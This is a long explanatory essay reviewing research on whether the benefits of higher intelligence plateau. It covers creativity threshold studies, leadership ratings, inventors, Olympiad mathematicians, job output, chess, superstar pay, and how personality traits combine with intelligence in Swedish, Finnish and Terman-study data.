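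Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that Guilford understood the difference between a triangular chart and a threshold. He and his colleague Christensen compared 45 tests of divergent thinking with IQ scores. Of the 25 charts for tasks based on word meanings, 20 were roughly triangular, but none had a break in the line, and they rejected the threshold.

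Gladwell, in *Outliers*, extended the idea of an IQ threshold from creativity tests to success in general. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, traced his claim to a 1980 book by the psychologist Arthur Jensen. Jensen had written that a 30-point difference matters more between IQs of 70 and 100 than between 130 and 160. That describes diminishing returns, a much weaker claim than no returns.

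### Splitting the sample at IQ 120

The oldest way to look for a threshold is to divide people into those above and below IQ 120 and calculate the correlation in each group. This method is unreliable because restriction of range shrinks the correlation among the very able.

*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 849 correlations between the two from 112 studies and found an average of .25. If that relationship were equally strong at every level of ability, the correlation would be about .21 below IQ 120 and .10 above it. A study of 400 typical people would have only about 36 in the upper group. Roughly nine times in ten, the correlation would be statistically significant below IQ 120 but not above it, and the study could report a threshold that did not exist.

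The best-known meta-analysis, published by Kyung Hee Kim in 2005, shows little sign of an IQ threshold for creativity. According to Gerwig and colleagues, it found correlations between IQ and creativity of .235 below IQ 120 and .201 above it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Kim used four IQ bands instead of two, the results were mixed. But a meta-analysis can sort samples only by their average IQ, and a sample that averages 115 may include many people above 120. Gerwig and colleagues decided not to repeat the test for this reason.

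Weiss and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier studies, five of which had reported a threshold. Two of the five put it at IQ 120, but the researchers had split their samples at that score, so they could not have found a threshold anywhere else. Two studies that deliberately included many gifted students, with 1,328 and 1,070 participants, found no threshold. These two studies deserve more weight than most because they had far more people in the range where the correlation is supposed to disappear.

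### Letting the data choose the breakpoint

Segmented regression avoids choosing a cut in advance. The researcher fits two straight lines that meet at some IQ, tries many meeting points, and tests whether the slope changes by more than chance would produce.

Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, applied this method to 297 adults, who thought of unusual uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer and answered questions such as "What can make noise?" Four students rated the originality of the ideas. The break came at about IQ 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for a lenient measure of originality, and 120 for a demanding one that required many original ideas. The researchers took this as support for the threshold hypothesis where the quality of ideas is concerned. Another reading is that easier tasks stop distinguishing between able people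 at a lower IQ.

Other researchers using the method have put the break in different places again:

| Sample | Creativity measure | Estimated break (IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| 297 adults (Jauk and colleagues) | Number of ideas | 85 |
| Same adults | Originality, lenient | 100 |
| Same adults | Originality, demanding | 120 |
| Chinese students | Number of ideas | 109 |
| Same students | Originality | 117 |
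| United Arab Emirates | Creativity test | 100 |
| Russia | Creativity test | 128 |

The estimates are also imprecise. The margin of error for the Emirati figure ran from 76 to 124.

Careless test-taking can make a threshold appear where none exists. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, noticed that a few of Jauk's participants had measured IQs of around 60. This was surprising among volunteers recruited through a newspaper and a university mailing list, so they suspected that some people had not tried. They simulated 400 people with an average IQ of 120 whose true intelligence and creativity were unrelated, then reduced both of each person's scores by the same proportion to represent illness, confusion or low motivation. The reduction was small for most people and large for a few.

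The reduced scores correlated at .31, with a significant break at IQ 120. The correlation was .32 below the break and −.09 above it. Careless people do badly on both tests, which creates a correlation at the lower end. Hardly anyone gets a very high score without trying, so the correlation disappears at the top. Sorjonen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how common such carelessness is in real studies.

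Weiss and colleagues looked for a threshold in two more samples, 456 Austrian students aged 13 to 20 and 438 adults. They used segmented regression and a newer technique that estimates the pattern of creativity scores at several levels of intelligence, giving the most weight to people close to each level. They found no threshold by any method and recommended abandoning the hypothesis.

Their data cannot support quite so firm a conclusion, because only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other scored above IQ 120. If we estimated the slope from 47 such people alone, the margin of error would be about 0.7 SD of creativity per SD of IQ, while the slope itself is only about 0.2. A study would need around 700 people above IQ 120 to reliably distinguish a slope of 0.25 from zero.

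In *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in a Hong Kong enrichment programme. The students' average IQ was about 120. They took Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test that uses visual patterns, and listed uses for everyday objects as a measure of creativity. When the researchers placed a break at IQ 120, creativity rose with IQ both below and above it. The slope was lower above the break, but the difference was not significant.

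The breakpoint estimated from the data was IQ 102. Each extra IQ point was associated with about 0.10 more ideas below that score and about 0.03 more above it. Twenty extra points at the top of the scale would therefore correspond to roughly half an idea more, compared with an average of between 11 and 12 ideas per student.

The evidence for even this break is mixed. A test for any change of slope gave a result that chance would produce about one time in a hundred. But on a standard measure that penalises complicated models, a line with a break beat a straight line by only about 2 points, and Chiang and colleagues treat a lead of 6 to 10 as strong evidence. The break also fell with age, from about 110 in children under 10 to about 95 in the oldest students. Only about one student in ten would have scored below 102, and a few children who weren't trying could account for some of the steep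 slope there. The study is good evidence against a complete plateau but weaker evidence of diminishing returns. It also counted ideas without judging their quality.

### Testing whether intelligence is necessary

Guilford's original claim, that creativity requires intelligence, needs a different test. Necessary-condition analysis uses a scatter plot of creativity against intelligence, where people with low intelligence and high creativity would appear in the upper left corner. The researcher draws a line along the top edge of the dots and measures the empty space above it. A large empty space suggests that low intelligence limits creativity.

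*Is creativity without intelligence possible?* (Karwowski, Dul and colleagues, 2016) tested whether intelligence is a necessary condition for creativity, using eight studies with 12,255 participants. The researchers found a consistent pattern across the studies and concluded that intelligence is clearly necessary, although the evidence for a threshold is mixed.

That conclusion may be too strong, because people with very low intelligence and very high creativity would be rare anyway. The eight studies averaged about 1,500 participants each. If intelligence and creativity were unrelated and both followed bell curves, we would expect less than one person in a sample of that size to have an IQ below 70 and a creativity score more than two SDs above average. Sorjonen and colleagues add that the method can indicate a strong effect merely because most people score high on one test and low on the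 other. Weiss and colleagues object that the method ignores sampling error and that a few unusual people can change the result. Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns only what people need to reach a given level of creativity, not whether an IQ of 150 is more useful than an IQ of 130.

### Creativity tests and creative achievement

Writing a good novel or inventing a new kind of engine can take years and depends on knowledge of the field, unlike thinking of uses for a hairdryer. Jauk and colleagues therefore also asked their participants about their achievements in eight areas, including literature, science and cooking. They found no threshold for achievement, which continued to rise with intelligence even at fairly high IQs.

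Overall, intelligence test scores correlate weakly with creative achievement. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average of .16. The correlation was higher for science than for the arts or everyday creativity, but an earlier meta-analysis by Kim found only .06 for science, so the difference between fields is not settled.

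The correlation between intelligence and achievement is weak partly because of how researchers measure achievement. One common questionnaire covers ten fields, from architecture to cookery, and scores each on a scale from no training to major awards. The total score combines fields where intelligence helps with fields where it makes little difference. On a similar questionnaire, the correlation with intelligence ranged from about zero for cooking and sport to .18 for science and engineering.

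The 2021 meta-analysis also left out studies of gifted people, a limitation that *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* discusses. The meta-analysis therefore does not include the SMPY results, in which patents and publications kept rising with ability within the top 1 per cent. Those results contradict Gladwell's claim and are more relevant to it than any test of divergent thinking.

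### Work, health and other outcomes

Personnel psychologists have generally assumed that job performance rises in a straight line with ability. Antonakis and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Coward and Sackett as typical of this view. They also cite a 2013 study by Ganzach and colleagues, who found that pay did not rise in a straight line with intelligence and suggested that earlier studies had been too small to detect a curve.

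Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether the relationship between ability in youth and later outcomes departs from a straight line. They used four long-running studies that had followed a total of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States from as early as 1957. Ability was positively related to most outcomes in education, work, health and social life, although for some the link was close to zero. Nearly all the departures from a straight line were too small to matter in practice. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tests, reached a similar conclusion from its own data. Correlations between IQ and the outcomes it measured differed little between people of low, average and high IQ, except on a score for being a good employee.

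A sample as large as Brown and colleagues' should include over 4,000 people above IQ 120, so a general plateau there would have been hard to miss. It should include only about 65 people above IQ 145, not all of whom would have data on every outcome, so the finding provides little evidence about the rarest levels of ability.

People often suspect that high intelligence harms mental health. In a study reported in PsyPost's *Standard mental health tests may be inaccurate for highly intelligent people*, researchers could not tell whether highly intelligent people had worse mental health. It appeared to worsen at high IQs, but the questionnaires did not work the same way at every level of intelligence. For example, a gifted person's intense concentration might look like a symptom.

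### Leaders who seem too clever

The best evidence that too much intelligence can hurt comes from ratings of leaders. Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that followers stop understanding a leader who is far more intelligent than themselves. In his model, people can understand a leader up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic.

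Let z be the leader's distance above the group's average in SDs, and Φ(z) the share of the group below the leader. The share who are less intelligent than the leader but can still follow is Φ(z) − Φ(z−1), and the share who could criticise is 1 − Φ(z). The first share exceeds the second by the most when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the group's average. The best IQ for a leader therefore depends on the group's average. A leader with an IQ of 148 would be too clever for most groups but about right for one that averages 130.

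Simonton, Antonakis and House tested Simonton's prediction on middle managers, mostly in Europe. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how each manager behaved, and 171 of the managers also took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test. The researchers estimated that the people being managed had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings of good leadership to peak at a manager IQ of 124. For eight of the ten kinds of behaviour that people associate with good leadership, ratings peaked at about 120 and were clearly falling by the high 120s. The researchers also expected very clever managers to be rated higher on bad leadership, but did not find this.

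Antonakis and colleagues found that their result held when they removed an unusual case, and that their model better predicted the ratings of managers left out of the calculation when it included intelligence. But the decline depends on few people. Given the average and spread of the scores, we would expect only about ten of the 171 managers to have scored 130 or higher. The researchers also fitted a symmetrical curve, which can turn downwards even when the true relationship only levels off. Many of the managers probably took the test in their second language, so some scores may be too low.

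The ratings also measure how managers come across, which may differ from how well they do the job. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against concluding that high intelligence does not matter for leadership. They cite Simonton's research on US presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at .55 with historians' ratings of performance, although the brightest presidents had won their elections by the narrowest margins. The intelligence estimates have the weaknesses of any IQ inferred from biography. Antonakis and colleagues expect ratings of chief executives to peak at a much higher IQ than those of middle managers, because a chief executive's job involves more problem-solving and less daily contact with staff.

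## Fields where extra ability pays a lot and fields where it pays little

Brown and colleagues found that most outcomes rise roughly linearly with ability, but the slope can be steep or shallow. One way to compare fields is to measure the percentage by which an outcome rises with each additional SD of ability, as far up the scale as the data allow.

### Finnish inventors

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, matched the names on European patent applications to Finland's population registers. Among 1.45 million people born between 1953 and 1981, they found 9,844 inventors, including about 1.2 per cent of the men. For many of the men, they also had scores from an army visuospatial test, in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern.

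According to Terviö, who cites the same team's work, about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on this test are inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. The share rises all the way up the scale. Yet *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), a study of young mathematicians, describes the correlation between the Finnish test and inventing as relatively weak.

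Both descriptions can be right. Suppose that inventiveness and test scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.35, that the most inventive 1.2 per cent of men become inventors, and that the top scorers average 2.5 SD above the mean. Then 7 per cent of the top scorers will be inventors, compared with about 0.4 per cent of men who score below the median. But the correlation between test score and whether a man is an inventor will be only about 0.10, because nearly 99 per cent of men are not inventors. In this model, a man's chance of becoming an inventor is 0.8 per cent at IQ 100, 2.1 per cent at 115, 4.8 per cent at 130 and 9.9 per cent at 145. Each step at least doubles the chance, although average inventiveness rises by the same amount each time.

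Parents' education also matters a great deal. Nineteen per cent of male inventors had a parent with a master's degree, compared with 6 per cent of the population. To test whether this education was itself a cause, Aghion and colleagues used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19, which shrank in some places as Finland opened new universities. In families where distance determined whether a parent got a master's degree, having a parent with one raised a son's chance of inventing by 4 to 9 percentage points. For a randomly chosen son, the estimate was 2.4 points, nearly as much as the model's estimate for moving from IQ 115 to IQ 130. The results were similar among men with known test scores, so inherited ability probably does not explain them. The effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s.

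### Mathematical Olympiads

Agarwal and Gaule studied all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils under 20. Each country sends up to six competitors, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. The researchers looked up the competitors' doctorates in mathematics, their prizes, and their publications and citations up to 2015. The sample includes people who later gave up mathematics, because the researchers chose it by teenage performance alone.

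The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. The table shows the increase in three achievements associated with 11 more points, based on the researchers' estimates for a single point. The final column gives the increase the normal model predicts if the correlation between score and achievement is 0.3.

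| Achievement | Average participant | With 11 more points | Times as likely | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 33% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics | 0.2% | 0.53% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The table shows the largest multiples for the rarest honours, which fits Agarwal and Gaule's suggestion that talent may matter even more for exceptional achievements than for routine research. But the normal model produces nearly the same pattern with one correlation throughout, so steady returns are enough to explain it.

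Agarwal and Gaule also compared Olympiad medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics with other mathematicians. The 145 gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from ten leading universities. Only about ten of the 4,710 participants won one, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but so wide a gap is unlikely to be chance. *Invisible geniuses*, a shorter account of the research, gives the example of Grigori Perelman, who had a perfect score at the 1982 Olympiad and later proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces.

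Large countries pick their six competitors from millions of pupils, so these results concern people far above the IQ of 120 at which Gladwell thought the advantage ended. But Agarwal and Gaule use Olympiad scores, not IQ, to measure teenage problem-solving, which could come from innate ability, practice or both. Pupils who love mathematics probably train harder and are also more likely to become mathematicians, so some of the link between scores and publications may reflect interest. The results also count people who left mathematics as having published nothing, so part of the rise in publications with score comes from more high scorers entering the profession rather than from better work by those who entered.

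### The same score in a poorer country

About half of the competitors came from high-income countries and 11 per cent from low-income ones. Those from low-income countries scored about three points higher on average than those from high-income countries. But Agarwal and Gaule found that, among people with equal scores, those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and about half as likely to earn one from a leading university.

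The reported figures for this group are 34 per cent fewer publications and 56 per cent fewer citations, but these are differences on a logarithmic scale read as percentages. An exact conversion gives about 29 and 43 per cent. By the same estimates, the disadvantage is as large as the effect of scoring 12 or 13 points lower at the Olympiad, which is more than one standard deviation of the scores.

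Agarwal and Gaule could not determine the cause. Pupils in poor countries may enter the contest mainly to get into a good university, or may train so intensively that their scores overstate their ability. Weak universities at home and better-paid careers outside science could also keep them out of research. Medallists from poor countries were no more likely than those from rich countries to work in other academic fields, and Agarwal and Gaule found no clear sign that more of them had gone into industry.

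If participants from poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich countries, the whole group would have published about 10 per cent more papers and received 17 per cent more citations. This estimate leaves out people whose talent nobody discovered. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but won 64 per cent of the gold medals, and talent is unlikely to be so unevenly spread.

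### Ordinary jobs

In 1990 John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch collected studies of how much workers in the same job differ in output. The SD of output was about 19 per cent of the average worker's output in simple jobs, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in complex ones. A worker two SDs above average in output would produce 38 per cent more than an average colleague in a simple job, and nearly twice as much as an average colleague in a complex one.

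Workers in simple jobs differ little in output, partly because the work limits how much anyone can do. A cashier cannot serve customers who have not arrived, and an assembly worker cannot work faster than the line. The estimates may still be too high. Hunter and his colleagues adjusted them upward for restriction of range, and Sackett and colleagues later rejected a similar adjustment to the correlation between ability and performance.

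Only part of the spread in output comes from differences in ability. We can estimate that part by multiplying the spread by the correlation between ability and job performance. With Sackett and colleagues' correlation of .31, one extra standard deviation of ability raises output by about 6 per cent in simple jobs, 10 per cent in moderately complex ones and 15 per cent in complex ones. The correlation may also be higher in complex jobs, which would widen the gap.

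### Chess

Intelligence predicts chess skill less well among good players than among beginners. In 2016, the psychologist Alexander Burgoyne and his colleagues pooled the available studies and found that reasoning ability correlated with chess skill at roughly .3 among players without an official rating, and at less than half that among rated players. The correlation was also weaker among adults than among children.

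One explanation is that intelligence helps people learn the game but matters less after thousands of hours of practice, when players know many positions by heart. Another is restriction of range. If the rated players were the best tenth of all players, that alone would cut a correlation of .3 to about .13. The studies cannot separate the two explanations, so they do not show that returns to intelligence diminish in chess.

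The returns to intelligence among strong players are small under either explanation. With a correlation of .13 between intelligence and rating, and a rating SD of 200 points, a player one SD more intelligent than another will be rated 26 points higher on average. Under the standard rating formula, the higher-rated player can expect to score about 54 points in 100 games against the other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

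### Comparing the gains

| Group | Outcome | Gain from one SD more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in simple jobs | Output | 6% |
| Rated chess players | Points against an equally rated opponent | 7% |
| Workers in complex jobs | Output | 15% |
| Olympiad competitors | Mathematical publications | about 33% |
| Olympiad competitors | Citations | about 60% |
| Finnish men, from IQ 115 to 130 | Chance of inventing, modelled | about 130% |

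The comparison is rough because an SD among Olympiad competitors or rated chess players is not the same amount of ability as an SD in the whole population. The chance of inventing also rises steeply partly because inventing is rare. If we measured engineers' ordinary output instead of their chance of getting a patent, engineering would look more like the other complex jobs. Even so, extra ability appears to make several times as much difference in research as in routine work.

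### What makes the returns steep

In research mathematics and invention, one person or a very small group can produce a complete result. The median Finnish patent has two inventors. In a group this small, an exceptional member can contribute most of the important ideas, while one exceptional clerk in an office of a hundred has little effect on the office's total output.

Quick, clear feedback also helps. Other mathematicians can check a proof, and an engineer can find out whether a device works, so good ideas win more reliably than in fields where nobody can tell for years who was right. However, feedback is also quick in chess, where intelligence makes little difference among strong players. Skill does strongly affect chess results, since a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 points in 100 games. But frequent, reliable feedback also lets people of moderate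 ability improve through practice, so it strengthens the link between skill and results more than the link between intelligence and skill. Intelligence may matter more in research because the problems are new and people cannot practise the answers. The hardest Olympiad problems best predicted later research, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Cheap copying also increases the value of the best work. A surgeon can treat only one patient at a time, but a whole industry can use a new manufacturing process. A small improvement to the process is worth a great deal in total, so people who can make slightly better things become much more valuable.

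### Superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen described how low copying costs affect pay. His model of superstars mainly assumes that customers do not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that a performer can reach a larger audience with little extra effort. The most talented people then attract the largest audiences, and small differences in talent produce large differences in income.

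Suppose two programmers each write a program for filling in tax returns. One saves a typical customer $100 worth of time a year and the other saves $102. Both cost $20, and a million people each buy one. If nine in ten notice the difference and buy the better program, its author takes in $18 million and the other author takes in $2 million, so a program that is 2 per cent better earns nine times as much.

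If the better program had never existed, everyone would have bought the other one, and the total value of the time saved would have been $100 million instead of $101.8 million. The better author receives $18 million for a product that made customers better off by $1.8 million. If the two authors had instead filled in tax returns by hand for 200 clients each, the better one would have saved clients an extra $400 in total, and could not have charged much more than the other.

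Copying has therefore raised the value of the slight edge from $400 to $1.8 million, but it has raised the reward ten times as much. High pay in such a market is poor evidence that the top performer's work is far better than the runner-up's.

Rosen's model could help explain why Swedish men in the top 1 per cent of earners made twice as much as men just below them without having higher test scores. It cannot explain why scores level off, because in the model more talented people always earn more. For scores to level off, luck or something else must influence who comes first.

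Differences in scientists' career success may also overstate differences in their contributions. Agarwal and Gaule cite research which found that talented Russians displaced some American mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union, because universities had a limited number of posts. Somebody else in a high scorer's post might therefore have written some of the same papers. Agarwal and Gaule believe that when talented people leave mathematics, others cannot easily replace the lost work. The large differences in major prizes give some support to this view, but counts of prizes and papers cannot show how soon others would have made the same discoveries.

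### What makes the returns flat

Ability adds less to achievement when the result depends on other people's consent. Suppose a plan needs the agreement of five people. Good arguments can persuade three of them, but the other two will follow their own interests, and each independently has a one-in-two chance of agreeing. Even someone who argues perfectly has only a one-in-four chance of getting the plan accepted. Ability still helps in such cases, as the above-average test scores of Swedish politicians show.

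Slow experiments also limit the returns to ability. If a drug takes ten years to develop, two for thinking and eight for trials, someone who thinks twice as fast will finish in nine years, and someone who needs no time to think will still take eight. Ability saves more time if it improves the choice of experiments. If the eight years are four two-year trials, and a better scientist needs only two of them to find a drug that works, the project takes six years. The returns to ability in such fields therefore depend heavily on how much a person can work out before the trials begin.

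Luck makes extra ability matter less by weakening the correlation between ability and results. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.4, a person with an IQ of 145 is about twenty times as likely as a person of average IQ to reach the top 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, they are less than five times as likely. Luck matters less in fields that allow many independent attempts. A mathematician can try dozens of problems in a few years, while a party leader may fight only two or three national elections in a lifetime.

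## Traits that intelligence needs alongside it

Clever people may lack persistence, get on badly with colleagues or not want to run anything. Non-cognitive abilities such as drive, sociability and calm under pressure may add to what intelligence achieves, or intelligence may be worth little without them. In the second case, a brilliant person with one serious weakness could achieve very little, even though extra intelligence always helps people who have the other traits.

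### What an interview adds to a test score

Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, compared the Swedish army's ability-test and interview scores for 14,703 men born between 1965 and 1974 with their pay and benefits in 2006. Men who scored high on the test tended to score high in the interview too (correlation .39), so the researchers estimated how each score was related to pay and benefits among men with similar scores on the other.

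| Outcome in 2006 | One SD higher test score | One SD higher interview score |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | +8.9% | +6.9% |
| Wages, men with the same education and experience | +5.1% | +6.0% |
| Average annual earnings | +10% | +11% |
| Chance of receiving unemployment benefit | −1.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Chance of receiving any out-of-work support | −2.3 points | −4.2 points |

The interview score, a measure of non-cognitive ability, mattered most at the bottom of the earnings scale. One standard deviation more non-cognitive ability would raise earnings at the tenth percentile by about 43 per cent, at least two and a half times the effect of cognitive ability there. Among men with high interview scores, a low test score did not increase the risk of very low earnings, so a strong personality can make up for weak reasoning at this end of the scale.

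Above the median, cognitive ability had the larger effect on earnings, and each extra SD raised wages by more than the one before. Cognitive ability and the traits scored in the interview also reinforced each other. By the study's equation, a man who moves from an average test score to one SD above it gains about 14 per cent in wages if his interview score is two SDs above average, and about 8 per cent if it is two SDs below.

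These figures probably understate the effect of non-cognitive ability, because an interviewer's judgement is less consistent than a test. When Lindqvist and Vestman adjusted for this, its estimated effect on wages rose by 30 per cent, matching that of cognitive ability. But the psychologists had seen each man's test results before the interview, so the interview score may partly reflect intelligence.

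### The rising value of social skills

Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2022), in *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill*, found that the pay advantage of a high interview score in Sweden roughly doubled between 1992 and 2013, while the advantage of a high test score was fairly stable and declined modestly in the 2000s. The increase came from changes at the top of the wage scale and from men with high interview scores moving into better-paid occupations. In an earlier version, *The Rising Return to Non-Cognitive Skill* (2017), Edin and his co-authors also found that employers had come to give noncognitive skills more weight when promoting people to leadership. They suggest that firms increasingly need people who can coordinate work with others.

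Among Finnish men in their late thirties, the earnings advantage of extraversion rose between 2001 and 2015, while that of conscientiousness stayed the same and that of cognitive ability fell. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) report this in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, using data on almost half a million men from the Finnish army's personality questionnaire, which scores several traits separately. They measured extraversion by combining sociability and energy, and conscientiousness by combining dutifulness, deliberation and achievement striving. The economist David Deming found in 2017 that social skills had also become more valuable in the United States since the 1980s, and argued that they help people work in teams.

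Conscientious Finnish men stay in education longer and enter better-paid professions. Among men with the same years of schooling, conscientious men earn no more than others. Extraverted men leave school earlier but are less often unemployed and more often become managers.

The Finnish results differ from the Swedish ones in a way that matters for very able people. In Sweden, the growing reward for non-cognitive skill came from the top of the wage scale, but in Finland, the growing reward for extraversion came mostly from low earners who were more likely to have a job. Izadi and Tuhkuri also found that the combination of high cognitive and high non-cognitive ability became less important over the period, and that earnings grew fastest among men in the lowest third for cognitive ability and the highest third for extraversion. The extra reward for combining intelligence with other traits therefore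 appears in some data but is not a fixed feature of labour markets.

### Personality among men with very high IQs

Because everyone in Terman's study was highly intelligent, it can show what other traits add. Miriam Gensowski, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, reconstructed the yearly earnings of 595 of the men from age 18 to 75 and compared men with the same IQ, family background and childhood health who differed in personality. The table gives the main estimates from *Personality, IQ, and lifetime earnings* (Gensowski, 2018), as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported them.

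| One SD more of | Change in lifetime earnings | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +$567,000 | +17% |
| Extraversion | +$490,100 | +14% |
| IQ | +$184,100 | +5% |
| Agreeableness | −$267,600 | −8% |

Among the men Terman studied, conscientiousness appears to be worth three times as much as IQ in lifetime earnings, but this comparison understates the effect of IQ. Terman had excluded everyone below 135 or 140, so the men's IQs had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. Scaling the estimate up to the usual 15 points gives an extra 7.5 per cent in lifetime earnings, which is still less than half the figure for conscientiousness. Differences between childhood scores this high are also partly due to chance, to a large degree, which makes the estimated effect smaller. Higher IQ still went with higher earnings in this group, which is evidence against a plateau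 at 140.

The estimates for personality also have weaknesses. The working paper *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings* (Gensowski, 2014) put the gain from conscientiousness at about $750,000, a third more than the published figure. Parents and teachers rated the boys' extraversion in 1922, long before the boys had careers, but the men rated their own conscientiousness in 1940, at around 30. By then, those who were doing well may have been inclined to think of themselves as hard-working.

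Personality made no difference to these men's earnings early in their careers. Gensowski reports in her summary, *Personality Traits Affect What You Earn* (2018), that the large gains came between their forties and sixties. A study that measures gifted people's incomes at 33, as researchers did with SMPY's top 1 in 10,000, would therefore miss most of the effect.

Men with a master's degree or doctorate gained more than twice as much from these traits as men with less education. Among the highly educated, men one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness had 17 per cent higher lifetime earnings, compared with 7 per cent among the rest. Gensowski suggests that schooling and personality add more to earnings together than separately, perhaps because education gives access to managerial jobs where persistence and ease with people matter more.

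Some of the gain in lifetime earnings from conscientiousness and extraversion may come from living longer. Savelyev, in *Conscientiousness, Extraversion, College Education, and Longevity of High-Ability Individuals*, found that both traits were strongly related to how long the men in Terman's study lived.

### Sums, products and weakest links

William Shockley, one of the future Nobel laureates whom Terman's team had turned away, proposed the best-known model of how such traits combine. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he observed that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in simpler activities such as running a mile.

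William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires eight separate abilities. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, lists them: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, being determined enough to submit the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If output is the product of all eight, a scientist who is 50 per cent better than average at each produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as an average colleague. Large differences in output therefore don't require equally large differences in intelligence.

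The result depends on multiplying the abilities together. Suppose an average scientist scores 1 on each of the eight abilities, and one ability, thinking of good problems, grows tenfold while the others stay fixed. The table shows what happens to output under three rules. Under the first, output is the average of the eight scores, and under the weakest-link rule, it is the lowest score. The last column repeats the exercise for a scientist who writes only a tenth as well as average.

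| Rule | Average scientist | Ideas ten times better | Ideas ten times better, writing a tenth as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Product | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If output is the product of several traits, a weakness in one reduces it severely, but improving another doesn't bring diminishing returns. Ideas that are ten times better still multiply output by ten, however poor the writing. The improvement is worthless only under the weakest-link rule, where the weakest trait determines output. The choice of rule therefore matters most for a person or AI system whose reasoning improves enormously while nothing else does.

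Some abilities also have a limit. The blog post treats each of Shockley's eight factors as the chance of clearing a hurdle, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A scientist with a 50 per cent chance at each hurdle finishes one project in 256. Perfect judgement in choosing problems would only double that, to one in 128, while perfection at all eight would raise it 256-fold. A tenfold gain from one ability is possible only if that ability can keep growing, as the number or importance of someone's ideas can.

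A model in which output is the product of eight factors is also compatible with the moderate correlations in earlier sections. If the factors are independent and vary equally, each accounts for an eighth of the variation in the logarithm of output and so correlates with that logarithm at about .35. If intelligence were one of the eight, the top 1 per cent of producers would have an average IQ of about 114 under the normal model, although each extra IQ point would raise output by the same percentage at every level of intelligence.

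It is less certain how well this multiplicative model fits real laboratories. Zener (1968), who built on Shockley's work, showed a typical case in which more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years. We would expect this if one very low factor can make the whole product low, although some of those people may have had jobs that did not involve publishing. Zener (1970) applied the same idea to income, multiplying independent factors that each range from zero to a fixed maximum.

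But the lopsided pattern of output does not prove that abilities multiply. Readers of the blog post pointed out that early success brings money, staff and better colleagues, which would also lead a few people to produce far more than the rest. They added that a scientist who writes badly can find a co-author who writes well. Collaboration makes abilities combine more like a sum than a product, because one person's strength covers another's weakness.

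The Swedish wage data do not fit any of the three rules exactly. A low test score did not make low earnings more likely, but under a weakest-link rule it would be a handicap however good the interview score. A higher test score brought a larger percentage gain in wages to men with high interview scores, whereas a pure product would give every man the same percentage gain. At the upper end, the two abilities therefore reinforced each other slightly more than a product would.

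### How few people have everything

If achievement needs several traits at once, people who are outstanding in all of them should be very rare. In *The number of exceptional people* (2025), Gignac estimated how rare for intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability, which he regards as the three best predictors of success. He simulated 20 million people whose scores on each trait followed a bell curve. From earlier meta-analyses he took correlations of −.03 between intelligence and conscientiousness, .07 between intelligence and emotional stability, and .42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability.

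| Score on all three traits | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| Average or higher | 16% |
| +1 SD or higher | 0.94% |
| +2 SD or higher | 0.0085%, or 85 in a million |
| +3 SD or higher | 1 person in the 20 million simulated |

The last figure is rough because it rests on one simulated person. Calculating directly from the same correlations gives about one in 11 million. If the three traits were unrelated, only 12 people in a million would be at or above +2 SD on all of them.

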